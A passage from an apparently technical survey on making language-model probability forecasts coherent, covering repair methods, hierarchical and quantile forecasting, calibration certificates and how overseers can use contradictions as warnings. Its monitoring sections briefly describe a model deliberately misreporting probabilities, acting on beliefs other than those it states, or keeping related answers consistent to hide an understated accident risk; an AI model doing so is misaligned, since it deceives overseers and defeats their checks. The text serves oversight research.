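The planners could ask the other models further questions before submitting a final set of probabilities. GPT-5.5 always submitted a coherent set, but needed almost seven times as many calls as projection. Another option is to ask every model every question, repair each model's answers and average them. The average of coherent answers is coherent, but with four models this takes four calls per question.

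Projection had an advantage in this comparison because the software received the relations as formal constraints, while the prompt-based methods had to work from ordinary language. A planner may be worth its extra calls when nobody has written the relations down. The test measured only coherence, so it doesn't show which method gave the most accurate forecasts.

### Forecasts that must add up

Forecasters have long experience with *hierarchical* data, in which some quantities are sums of others. A retailer may forecast sales for each store and for the whole company, and the store forecasts should add up to the company forecast. These forecasts are of amounts rather than yes/no events, but forecasters face the same choice between building coherence in and repairing it afterwards.

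The usual repair is linear. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) writes it as

**reconciled forecasts = S · P · original forecasts.**

The matrix P turns all the original forecasts into revised forecasts for the lowest level, such as stores. The matrix S adds these up to get the totals, so the result is always coherent. MinT, a popular method, uses the P that minimises the total variance of the errors without adding bias.

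Suppose the forecasts are 100 for a company and 50 and 40 for its two stores, with unrelated errors. If all three are equally reliable, MinT changes them to 96.7, 53.3 and 43.3. If the company forecast has four times the error variance of each store forecast, MinT adjusts it further, and the results are 93.3, 51.7 and 41.7. MinT needs past forecast errors to estimate these variances, whereas plain least-squares projection doesn't.

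Large hierarchies can make this repair slow. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper on a set of open-source forecasting tools, reports run times for retail data from the M5 forecasting competition, which has tens of thousands of series. A version of MinT that skips the zeros in its matrices took about three minutes. Versions that stored the full matrices did not finish, and memory limited them more than time did. Reconciliation barely changed accuracy when the original forecasts already added up with almost no bias.

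In 2021, Rangapuram and colleagues introduced an alternative, HierE2E, which puts the projection inside a neural network so that training accounts for the adjustment. Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with repair on five datasets in *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*. They used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for "will the value be at most t?" over all thresholds t. Lower is better, and the scores below are multiplied by 1,000.

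| Dataset | DeepVAR, no constraint | Projection afterwards | Same projection in training | HierE2E | PERMBU-MinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 38.2 | 45.8 | 36.1 | 50.5 | 39.3 |
| Tourism | 92.5 | 100.7 | 98.9 | 103.1 | 77.1 |
| Tourism-L | 158.1 | 176.9 | 155.2 | 161.3 | – |
| Traffic | 40.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 67.7 |
| Wiki | 229.4 | 264.7 | 212.1 | 216.5 | 281.2 |

The first four methods are built on the same network, DeepVAR, which forecasts many series together. PERMBU-MinT is a statistical method that reconciles its forecasts afterwards.

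Training with the projection gave better scores than adding it afterwards on all five datasets. The improvement was 12% to 23% on four of them and 2% on Tourism, where it was well within the variation between runs. Both approaches used the same network and the same type of projection, so this is the table's closest comparison between them.

The constraint didn't reliably improve accuracy. The unconstrained network beat the version trained with this projection on Tourism and Traffic, and beat the version with the projection added afterwards on every dataset. The guarantee about squared error doesn't rule this out, because CRPS also depends on how widely a forecast spreads its probability. The type of projection matters too. A version that gave every series equal weight in training scored 28.6 on Labour and 82.4 on Tourism, better than the version in the table, but only 60.6 on Traffic.

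Training with the projection took about twice as long as training the unconstrained network. Methods that drew 100 samples at each training step, as some earlier designs do, took 3.3 to 4.6 times as long as training with the projection.

Other comparisons also tend to favour building coherence in, though they often change the forecasting model at the same time. *CLOVER* (2023) presents a coherent network that beat the best alternative on five of six datasets, by 4% to 54%. It was 8% worse on Labour, the smallest dataset, where all the neural networks did worse than the statistical methods. Part of its large gain on the traffic data came from using related series as inputs rather than from coherence.

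*Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting* (2022) found that repair improved a standard network's forecasts on Favorita, a grocery sales dataset. A network with coherence built in and a different architecture did even better at all but one level of the hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026), a statistical model with a penalty for incoherence gave more reliable forecast ranges than the repair method MinT on simulated data.

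### Quantile forecasts that must not cross

A quantile forecast gives the value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. Suppose a model puts the 50% quantile of tomorrow's share price at 105 and the 90% quantile at 100. It then assigns a 90% probability to a price below 100 but only 50% to a price below 105, even though any price below 100 is also below 105. Forecasters call this *quantile crossing*, and it is the same mistake as a monotonicity error in a language model.

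Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining*, tested repairs on forecasts for 12 stocks. For each day, a neural network predicted nine quantiles of the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices. The quantiles had to be in order, and the opening and closing prices could not fall outside the range from the lowest price to the highest. Yu and colleagues compared projection with output layers that build in one or both of these rules.

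| Method | Days with crossed quantiles | Days with contradictory prices | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 87.7% | 51.5% | 6.66 |
| Projection | 0% | 0% | 6.56 |
| Sorting | 0% | 0% | 6.56 |
| Built-in quantile order | 0% | 22.0% | 6.96 |
| Built-in price rules | 94.9% | 0% | 7.26 |
| Both built in | 0% | 0% | 8.53 |

Average quantile loss penalises quantiles for being too high or too low, so lower is better. Projection lowered this loss for all 12 stocks, while the layer with both rules raised the average by 28%. That layer calculates each upper quantile by adding a positive amount to the one below it, so an error in one quantile carries over to all those above it.

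The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the built-in layers because Yu and colleagues chose each network's settings for its unconstrained version, then reused them when retraining it with the new layers. The averages also mix currencies, and one stock priced in pence accounts for about two-thirds of the loss without repair. But statistical tests across the 12 stocks also favoured projection over each built-in layer.

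Projection also removed every contradiction from the forecasts of eight pretrained forecasting models without retraining them, and it lowered the average loss by up to about 2%. A user who can't change a model's parameters can still repair its forecasts this way.

*OrderFusion* (2025), an earlier study of electricity prices, introduced the layer that builds in quantile order. In that study, forecasts from separate networks for each quantile crossed about 2% of the time, and sorting them gave about the same accuracy as the built-in layer. Building the order in is therefore not always worse than sorting afterwards.

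Repair doesn't fix a model that describes the data badly. *Crossing penalised CAViaR* (2025) found that sorting the predicted quantiles barely improved traditional quantile models and didn't improve newer models already fitted with a penalty on crossing.

Sorting can also spoil calibration. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) constructs a repeating sequence of eight outcomes in which half fall below the forecasts for the 50% quantile and three-quarters fall below those for the 75% quantile. The two forecasts cross once in each cycle. Sorting them at that step swaps which one the outcome falls below, so the shares become 3/8 and 7/8 and neither matches its quantile level.

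### Constraints during training or afterwards

Engineers face a similar choice when a network's output must obey physical or operational limits. They can add a penalty for breaking the limits, project the output after training, or train the network with the projection in place.

Penalties can match the accuracy of a projection layer, but they leave some violations. In a curve-fitting test in *ENFORCE* (2025), a penalty reduced the typical error from 7.84% to 6.86%, but the output still exceeded the upper limit in 4% of cases. A projection layer was about as accurate and enforced the limits.

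Projecting only after training can give a poor result because the nearest permitted answer isn't always the best one. Suppose we want to minimize (a − 1)² + 9(b − 1)², and a and b must sum to 1. Without the constraint, the best answer is a = 1 and b = 1. The nearest permitted answer is a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which gives 2.5, but a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 gives only 0.9. *Pinet* (2025) warns that adding the projection only at the end can strongly reduce performance for this reason. *Only Project Once* (2026) confirms that networks trained with a penalty can give poor solutions after projection.

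This argument is weaker for probabilities, because the true probabilities of events are always coherent, whereas the best unconstrained plan in the example breaks the rule. A model that learned the true probabilities perfectly would need no repair. Real models have limited data and capacity, so training with the projection may still help them use both better.

Utkarsh and colleagues also compared the options on four physics problems whose solutions must obey a conservation law. On each problem, the better of their two built-in versions had a lower CRPS than both the penalty and projection afterwards. The other version could do much worse. On the hardest problem, its CRPS was 14.1, compared with 7.5 for the better version and 7.9 for projection afterwards. Among the networks trained to minimise the CRPS, the unconstrained one had the lowest squared error on one of the four problems.

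Training with the constraint had the greatest advantage when the permitted set was curved. In three such tests, models trained this way had a CRPS between 24% and 60% of that for projection afterwards. Conditional probabilities also have a curved coherent set, so the result may be relevant to them, but nobody has tested this on a language model's answers.

### Comparisons on language models

No study seems to have compared a probabilistic program, a constraint layer, coherence training and projection on both accuracy and cost, using the same language model and questions. The closest comparison is Kotawala's test, described earlier, in which asking directly for a joint distribution gave more accurate forecasts than projection.

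Other attempts to get consistency from the model itself can make its predictions worse. In the same comparison, a method Kotawala calls prompted self-consistency worsened the Brier score from 0.220 to 0.314.

Potash provides another partial comparison. It measures the accuracy of direct answers and of answers assembled from their parts, which are coherent with those parts by construction. When the prompt included all the numbers, the average error in log-odds was 0.11 for the assembled answers and 0.09 for the direct ones. When the prompt used only words, the errors were 0.72 and 0.69. Assembling the answer removed the contradiction but didn't improve accuracy, because the models' answers about the parts were roughly as inaccurate as their direct answers.

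### Costs and guarantees

| Approach | Cost to build | Cost per query | Effect on accuracy | Scope of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic program | Writing and testing a program for each topic | A calculation that can be slow for large programs | Depends on the program's assumptions, which are often wrong | All questions about the program's variables, if the answers share one run |
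| Constraint layer | Formal rules and extra training, about twice the usual time in one test | One pass through the network and the layer | Large gains on some tasks, losses on others | Answers computed together, under the declared rules |
| One query for a joint distribution | A list of the worlds | One longer query, which soon becomes impractical as questions are added | Best score in Kotawala's comparison | Everything that follows from the listed worlds |
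| Training for coherence | Training data with known relations, and checks for collapse | None | Usually little or no loss, sometimes a gain | None |
| Tool-using planner | A prompt and access to other models | About 5 to 7 calls per question | Unknown | None |
| Projection | A list of relations | One call per question and about a millisecond for a small group | Lowers total squared error if the relations are true, often by very little | The questions repaired together, under the declared relations |

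## What does incoherence tell an overseer?

An overseer, meaning whoever decides whether to act on a model's answers, can treat contradictory probabilities as a warning even when nobody knows the right answers, because they can't all be right. In tests, answers that contradicted each other were also less accurate on average. Coherence is much weaker evidence that answers are right than contradiction is that some are wrong, and a design that guarantees coherence removes the warning even when the answers are inaccurate.

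### Coherence and accuracy across models

More coherent models also tended to forecast stock returns better. Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by arbitrage profit and by Brier score, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Someone choosing a model before any outcomes are known could therefore use coherence as a rough guide to accuracy.

The models probably differed less in what they knew about stocks than in how much avoidable error they added, so the coherent ones didn't necessarily know more. All the Brier scores were between 0.197 and 0.216. If returns follow a bell curve, a forecaster who ignores the recent data and always gives the bell curve's probabilities scores about 0.205.

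Some of that error comes directly from incoherence. Mistral Small 3.2 had an average arbitrage profit of 0.199, so least-squares repair would lower its total squared error over the 14 events by at least 0.04 on average, or about 0.003 per event. The reduction would be larger if several of its answers were far off.

Memorization could also strengthen the correlation. Several models' training data extended past the dates in the test, and a model that had memorized an outcome would be both accurate and coherent about it. But no model can have memorized many of the outcomes, because its Brier score would then have been far below 0.197.

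Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters on questions whose outcomes became known later. Forecasters' scores on some consistency checks had a correlation above 0.9 with their Brier scores, while other checks gave little indication of accuracy. An overseer therefore needs some questions with known outcomes to find out which checks are informative.

### Incoherence within one model

An overseer usually has one model and wants to know which of its answers to doubt. Potash compared the size of each residual, the gap in log-odds between a direct answer and one assembled from its parts, with the direct answer's error. Larger residuals went with larger errors in all seven models:

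| Model | Rank correlation | Average error, residual at most 0.1 | Average error, residual above 0.5 | Cases above 0.5, out of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 |
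| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 |

The errors are also in log-odds. An error of 0.25 is about 6 percentage points near 50%, while an error of 1.68 would turn a true 50% into 84%.

Part of the relationship between incoherence and error is unavoidable. If the direct and assembled answers are 0.8 apart, at least one must be 0.4 or more from the truth. The two errors must add up to at least the residual, the gap between the answers, but either answer may be the accurate one.

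Difficulty probably explains another part of the correlations. They combine items that state every probability with items that use only words such as "usually", and both residuals and errors were larger on the second kind. A large residual may partly reflect a vague question, which the overseer can often recognize by reading it. The error on the word-only items also includes any difference between the number a model chose for "usually" and the number Potash had in mind.

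A residual can still reveal a specific mistake in reasoning. One item described 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Potash asked how likely a randomly chosen battery from either line would be to keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which was the success rate only among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly.

That answer is too high because most of the slowly charged batteries came from the older line, where slow charging worked better. The success rate with slow charging was 0.79 on the older line, which made 54% of the batteries, and 0.39 on the newer one. The correct answer is 0.54 × 0.79 + 0.46 × 0.39 = 0.605. DeepSeek gave all these components correctly in separate queries, so an overseer could detect the mistake from the residual of 0.30 without an answer key.

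Whether the assembled answer is the better one depends on the model. When the residual was above 0.5, the assembled answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini, 38% for DeepSeek and 28% for Haiku. To know which answer to trust, an overseer needs to test that model on some questions with known answers.

### What contradictions prove about calibration

Kato worked out how much an auditor can prove about a model's calibration from its answers alone. The auditor can sometimes prove that the model is miscalibrated, but never that it is calibrated. For example, a forecaster who says "90% rain, 10% dry" every day is coherent, but an auditor can't tell from those answers how often it rains.

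A contradiction on a particular day doesn't prove miscalibration either. The earlier forecaster who always answered 50% for dry weather gave contradictory answers every day, but all of those answers were calibrated.

Contradictions that remain on average prove miscalibration. If the answers to "Will it rain?" and "Will it be dry?" are each calibrated, their averages equal the frequencies of rain and dry weather, which sum to one. If the averages sum to 1.19, the two calibration errors total at least 0.19, or an average of 0.095 per question. For Jev's separate yes/no answers about three exclusive labels, this minimum error was 0.047 per label on the items tested.

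An auditor can sometimes prove more by looking at individual answers. Suppose four types of day are equally common, and a forecaster gives these probabilities:

| Type of day | Rain | Dry | Bets of half a unit | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | buy rain | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | sell rain | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | buy rain and dry | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | sell rain and dry | 0.125 |

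The answers to each question average 0.5, so the averages are coherent. But a bettor who chooses each bet by looking only at that question's price can still make a guaranteed average profit of 1/16. For example, the bettor always buys "dry" at 0.75 and never trades it at 0.50.

This profit proves that the answers are miscalibrated, because such bets would break even against calibrated answers. If it were dry on 75% of the days when the price was 0.75, buying at that price would gain nothing on average. The average calibration error of the two questions must therefore be at least 1/16.

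These answers alone do not imply an average error larger than 1/16. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecaster gives rain a probability of 1. The "rain" answers are perfect, and half of the days given a "dry" probability of 0.50 are dry, as forecast. The "dry" answers of 0.75 and 0.25 are each off by 0.25, and each is given on a quarter of the days. The error is therefore 1/8 for "dry" and zero for "rain", which averages 1/16.

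An auditor who measures the contradiction on each day and averages the results gets 3/16, three times as much. The sum is off by 0.50 on the first two types of day and 0.25 on the other two, or 0.25 and 0.125 per question. This average is a valid lower bound on a stricter kind of calibration error, which compares answers with frequencies separately for each pair of answers. Reporting it as the ordinary calibration error would overstate what the auditor has proved.

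Kato also shows that an auditor can't assign the error to a particular question. If the answers to "A" and "not A" sum to 1.19 on average, all the error could be in either one. At least one of them must have an error as large as the proven average, but the auditor needs outcomes or an assumption about one of the questions to tell which.

### A bound that doesn't jump

A tiny change in the answers can make the exact bound jump. With only the first two types of day, the auditor can prove no error. But if the "dry" answers are changed to 0.49 on the first type and 0.51 on the second, a bettor can tell the type of day from the "dry" answer and adjust the stake, so the proven error jumps from 0 to 0.255. Rounding the answers to one decimal place returns it to 0.

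An alarm that depends on rounding is of little use for monitoring. Kato therefore limits how quickly the bettor's stake may change with the price. If H is that limit and the "dry" answers are 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε, the bound becomes

**(1/4 + ε/2) × min(1, Hε).**

With H = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is only about 0.005. The smoother bound can be much weaker than the exact bound, but for any H above zero it is positive whenever the exact bound is. Detecting a small positive value may take a lot of data.

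### Seven certificates of miscalibration

Kato tested the method on four models. Two are decision models, Jev and the open model Eikos-4B. The others are Qwen3.5-4B, on which Eikos is based, and a DeBERTa classifier that judges whether a text supports a statement. The test texts came from two datasets: AG News, which contains news articles sorted into four topics, and DBpedia-14, which contains encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 categories.

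For each text, the model chose among all the labels, then answered separate yes/no questions about whether each label applied and whether it did not. For the encyclopedia entries in DBpedia-14, it also judged five groups of labels. This gave 12 probabilities for each news article and 47 for each encyclopedia entry.

Software then bet against these probabilities without seeing the correct labels. It chose each stake using only earlier texts and counted only the profit it would make whatever the correct labels were. It also tracked an imaginary sum of money that could grow only by luck if the calibration error was below a given size. When the sum reached 140 times its starting value, Kato rejected that size as too small. An auditor using this procedure can check the result at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm.

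Kato fixed the settings and registered the plan before collecting the main data. All seven tests gave a positive *certificate*, a lower bound on the average calibration error:

| Model | AG News | DBpedia-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | not run |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.032 |

The chance that any of the seven is a false alarm is at most 5% if the texts arrived in random order and the declared relations are true. Jev's pilot run on DBpedia-14 gave a bound of zero and did not meet the registered condition for continuing.

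The certificates first became positive after 170 to 1,580 texts, so an auditor could have detected the problem fairly quickly. Their values were also between about half and nine-tenths of the calibration error that Kato estimated using the correct labels.

A simpler test that used only the average answers did almost as well. It became positive first in all seven cases and ended higher than the main method in five. An overseer could start by checking whether the average answers to related questions are consistent, then use the more elaborate bets to look for contradictions that cancel out on average.

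If the overseer is unsure whether a declared relation is true, it is safer to leave it out, which can only weaken the bound.

### When a design removes the warning

A system built to be coherent passes all these checks no matter how wrong its probabilities are. If a sports forecasting program leaves out injuries, comparing its answers with each other cannot reveal the omission.

Repair also removes the warning if the software discards the original answers. Suppose one model gives a statement 0.9 and its negation 0.6, and least-squares repair changes these to 0.65 and 0.35. A second model gives 0.65 and 0.35 directly. The final probabilities are identical, although the first model's original answers were badly inconsistent.

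How much an overseer loses when contradictions are hidden depends on how informative they were. In Potash's test, the 25 cases where Gemini had large residuals were 19% of its cases but accounted for about 44% of its total error. GPT-6.1 Sol had only two such cases, which accounted for about 3% of its total error, so an overseer would lose much less if those were hidden.

As models improve, incoherence may shrink faster than error, making it a weaker warning sign. GPT-6.1 Sol's average residual was less than a third of GLM's (0.08 compared with 0.26), but its average error was only about a sixth smaller (0.34 compared with 0.41). Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors were in answers that agreed with each other.

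Training for coherence can also make a check less informative. Paleka and colleagues found that attempts to improve consistency tend to overfit to the checks used, as ArbitrageForecaster's results on "A and B" showed. Developers can keep some kinds of checks out of training and use them only for evaluation.

This is a reason to keep a record of the disagreement alongside the repaired answers, but not a good reason to act on the incoherent ones.

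### Keeping a record of disagreement

For repaired answers, the simplest solution is to save the original probabilities, the declared relations and the residual, which requires no extra calls to the model. The original probabilities matter most, because an auditor can use them to calculate other residuals later or redo the repair if one of the relations turns out to be false.

Some constraint layers produce a similar number. In the earlier cat and dog example, the semantic probabilistic layer removed forbidden combinations with a total probability of 0.34. A designer could log this total as a warning, but would first need to test whether it predicts errors. Training scores only the network's final probabilities, so it does little to keep the forbidden total low when the network is confident.

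The probabilities from a single probabilistic program don't conflict with each other, so an overseer has to compare them with something else. One option is to have several language models write programs independently. In Domke's rain example, some programs gave about 0.36 and others about 0.67, which would have shown the overseer that the answer depended heavily on the assumptions.

Agreement between programs is less informative because they may share a mistake. If two programs each had a 15% chance of being wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since many of the faulty programs in Xu and colleagues' tests used the wrong kind of distribution. Programs written by models from different developers, or by a model and a human expert, might share fewer errors.

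The overseer can also ask the underlying language model the same question directly, in a separate session, and compare its answer with the program's. This is close to Potash's test, so a large gap is probably a useful warning here too. But the two answers aren't fully independent if the same model supplied the program's numbers. If the model wrongly treats most news sources as careful, that error may appear in both the program and the direct answer.

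### Monitor, repair or escalate

For monitoring, an overseer has to separate real contradictions from ordinary variation. Paleka and colleagues treat each answer as the true probability p plus random noise with variance

**σ² p(1 − p),**

where σ sets how much noise to allow. This permits larger variations near 50% than near 0% or 100%. With σ = 0.05, for example, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points at 50% and 1.1 points at 5%.

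Suppose the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1.05. If both are near 50%, the gap is 1.4 standard deviations of the sum, which could easily be noise. If they are near 5% and 95%, the gap is 3.2 standard deviations and deserves attention. Paleka and colleagues leave measuring each forecaster's noise to future work, but repeated or reworded questions like Potash's could provide an estimate.

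A change in the residual shows that the answers have changed, but they may not have become less accurate. Kato warns that a higher certificate doesn't prove a higher calibration error, because each certificate is only a lower bound on that error. A loss of accuracy that leaves the residual unchanged is more dangerous. This happens if a disease becomes twice as common and a diagnostic model keeps giving the same answers. Overseers therefore still need to check answers regularly against real outcomes.

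Averages can also hide rare but serious errors. If a model badly underestimates the danger in one case out of 10,000, the average error barely changes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which develops the theory behind Scientist AI, argues that average calibration isn't a sufficient measure because honest prediction involves a trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

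Repair works best when the overseer trusts the declared relations. Software can skip repair when the residual is negligible. A very large residual may mean that the relation is wrong or that the model understood the questions differently. In one of Kotawala's groups, for example, the model assigned 0.92 to "A or B" but almost nothing to A and B separately. It would be safer to have someone read those questions before repairing the answers.

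The third option is to withhold an answer and pass the question to a person or a more expensive system. If a reviewer made no errors on the cases with residuals above 0.5, Gemini's total error would fall by almost half, but GPT-6.1 Sol's would hardly change. These figures come from a small test with invented facts, and real gains would be smaller because human reviewers make mistakes.

The threshold for escalating a contradiction to a person should also depend on the decision. Suppose software acts on any probability above 0.5. If repair changes an answer from 0.95 to 0.88, the software still acts, so the contradiction may not be worth a person's time. If repair changes an answer from 0.56 to 0.49, the software no longer acts, so escalation makes more sense even though the change is the same size.

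### How much can an overseer check?

Checks take little computation when all the questions concern one choice among a few labels. Each label is then one possible world, and finding the worst world for a bettor takes roughly one step for each pair of answer and label, or about 660 steps for Kato's 47 answers and 14 labels. Unrelated statements can have far too many possible worlds to list. An auditor can then use a larger but simpler set that includes all of them, which keeps the certificates valid but makes them weaker.

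Contradictions among conditional probabilities can be hard to find but easy to verify. As the earlier traffic example showed, a single failure of Emerson's equation proves a contradiction, and the equation contains only eight probabilities. A second AI could search a huge model for a failure and give the overseer those eight numbers as proof, which the overseer could check quickly without trusting that AI.

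Real answers vary slightly, so the overseer has to allow some tolerance. If each of the eight probabilities might be 5% too high or too low, the two sides of the equation could differ by a factor of about 1.5 without a real contradiction, but in the traffic example they differ by a factor of six.

Showing that no contradiction exists is much harder. Situational Intelligence's *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026) asks whether anyone can verify in polynomial time that a predictor's answers to many conditional questions are consistent. This matters for AI safety proposals that rely on honest predictions of harm. Emerson's hardness result makes a fast method unlikely for an overseer who works alone and needs exact consistency in every case.

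An overseer with a powerful assistant could in principle do better. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that a fast verifier can check any claim in a large class that includes this one by asking random questions of a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The prover can still need an enormous amount of computation, so this doesn't yet give a practical way to audit a large model.

Random spot checks are more practical. If 1% of the possible comparisons contain a contradiction, checking 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding one. If only one in a million does, the chance falls to 0.03%. An overseer can therefore rule out widespread incoherence with a few hundred comparisons, but should add more that involve the most important questions, such as the probability of a serious accident. Even checking every possible comparison would not reveal that a model had understated this probability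 if it had adjusted all its related answers to match.

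## Does a coherent report show what the model believes?

A model can give coherent answers that differ from what it believes, so treating its reports as beliefs requires other evidence, mainly that the reports predict what the model does. For the most capable models, they do so well, though not perfectly. No test so far can rule out that a model is misreporting on purpose.

### Whose probability is it?

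A probabilistic program's code determines the probability it gives, but a language model that wrote the code won't necessarily act on that probability. Like the medical model described earlier, it could report one probability and treat patients according to another. The reader can at least see the assumptions behind the program's answer. A designer who wants that answer to govern the decision can have ordinary code choose the treatment from it, so that the language model's own estimate no longer affects the choice.

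The probabilities from a constraint layer do come from the network that makes the decision, but their labels may be wrong. Suppose a driving system must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Engineers train it on correct stop-or-go decisions without telling it which of the two was present. The network can then learn to swap them. For a pedestrian at a green light, it gives "pedestrian" 0.02 and "red light" 0.97. Treating the two as independent, the layer calculates

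**P(stop) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.97.**

The decision is right and the three probabilities are coherent, but two of them describe the street wrongly. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues analysed such errors, called *reasoning shortcuts*, in 2023. They cause harm when someone reuses the concepts under a new rule. For example, an ambulance on an emergency call may pass a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian. Under that rule, the same network would give stopping a probability of 0.02 and drive on.

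More stop-or-go examples don't help, because the swapped labels fit them as well as the correct ones do, but labelling the pedestrians in some of the pictures would. In 2024 Marconato and colleagues proposed a way to manage without those labels, by averaging several networks trained to differ on the concepts. If half of them swap the labels, the average gives "pedestrian" and "red light" about 0.5 each and still gives stopping 0.97. These probabilities better reflect the system's uncertainty about the reason for stopping.

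A repaired probability may not match any probability the model computed. If a model assigns 0.8 to a claim in one session and 0.5 to its negation in another, least-squares repair changes these to 0.65 and 0.35. The second session implied 0.5 for the claim, so neither session put it at 0.65. The repaired value may be the better forecast, but it is a poor guide to what the model would have done in either session.

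Raw answers are the most direct evidence of what the model believes, but they depend partly on how the question is worded. When Matta and colleagues asked about 1,500 facts in two wordings each, confidence based on agreement among sampled answers shifted by 0.163 on average between wordings. Stated confidence shifted by only 0.025, but it was nearly always close to certainty, as in their other tests. They point out that incoherent answers mean that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the method doesn't measure them faithfully, or both. If the measurements stay the same under rewording and still conflict, the beliefs themselves are more likely to be incoherent.

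### What would count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state of a language model should meet before anyone calls it a belief. All four are matters of degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and probability, and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded.
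- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when it decides what to output.

Coherence alone doesn't show what a model believes, because many things other than belief are coherent. For example, an internal signal could track what would be true if Napoleon had won at Waterloo. It would obey every law of logic, since it describes a complete possible world, but it wouldn't be the model's view of the actual world. Accuracy isn't enough either. On a test made of settled facts, the true sentences are also the ones most scientists accept, so a signal that tracks scientific consensus would score as well as one that tracks truth.

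Herrmann and Levinstein had encountered this problem when testing probes, which other researchers had trained on models' internal activity to separate true sentences from false ones. On one set of common facts, a probe was right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A second method, which searched for a signal that behaved coherently, was also fragile. A gap between a probe's result and a model's stated probability therefore doesn't prove that the model is lying. Kevin Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that probes were often more accurate than a model's own answers simply because they were better calibrated on uncertain questions.

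Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to examine models' internals partly because language models in 2024 did little except produce text. Models now act as agents and choose among actions, so researchers can test the "use" condition by observing those choices.

### Do stated probabilities predict choices?

If a model's stated probability is the belief behind its decisions, those decisions should not help predict the outcome once the probability is known. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of a disease, and 30 of them have it. The reports are coherent and perfectly calibrated. But the model treats 40 patients, 20 of whom are ill, and leaves 60 untreated, 10 of whom are ill. Its decisions therefore reflect information about who was ill that the reports left out. Predicting the disease from both the reports and the treatment decisions would give a mean squared error of 0.183,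 which is 13% lower than the 0.210 from the reports alone.

Yamin and colleagues ran this test on GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They used four medical tasks and asked for the probability and the diagnosis in separate sessions. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the diagnoses contained information that the stated probabilities lacked, and recalibrating the probabilities did not remove the discrepancy. Adding the diagnosis improved predictions by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. For two of those three, the margin of error included zero.

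A model could pass this test by reporting random numbers and acting at random, so Yamin and colleagues added a second one. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that suit a sick patient. The choices clearly shifted that way in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly shifted the wrong way in one. The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities obeyed the law of total probability, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check. So the coherence of a model's stated probabilities doesn't show whether the model acts on them.

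More recent models do better. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models, the strongest being GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 questions about each case. The cases came from screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, with 500 from each. Three questions asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision. For each case, they inferred a number from some of a model's answers, then used it to rank pairs of cases where the model had responded differently to another question. For capable models, the ranking was correct 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

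A single stated probability was nearly as useful as the number inferred from all the other answers. For the best models, it kept over 90% of the predictive power above chance. For example, if the full set of answers ranked 90% of pairs correctly, the single stated probability would rank at least 86% correctly. This is the best evidence so far that asking a capable model for a probability reveals something that guides its choices. The evidence covers one-off decisions between two options, in a setting where the model had no evident reason to mislead.

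Ranking cases correctly is easier than acting at the right threshold. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision as a probability cutoff of one third, as a bet that wins two points or loses one, and as a penalty twice as high for missed cases as for false alarms. Someone maximising the expected result would treat all three alike. Weaker models often placed the bet only at a higher probability, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest model.

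A model's belief also depends on the session. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the preceding reasoning. A model's reports from two sessions can therefore contradict each other even if each matches what it believed at the time.

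Small models often fail even a simple version of the test. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, examined six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In one case, needless academic support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. Support is then worthwhile whenever the chance of dropping out is at least

**100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.091.**

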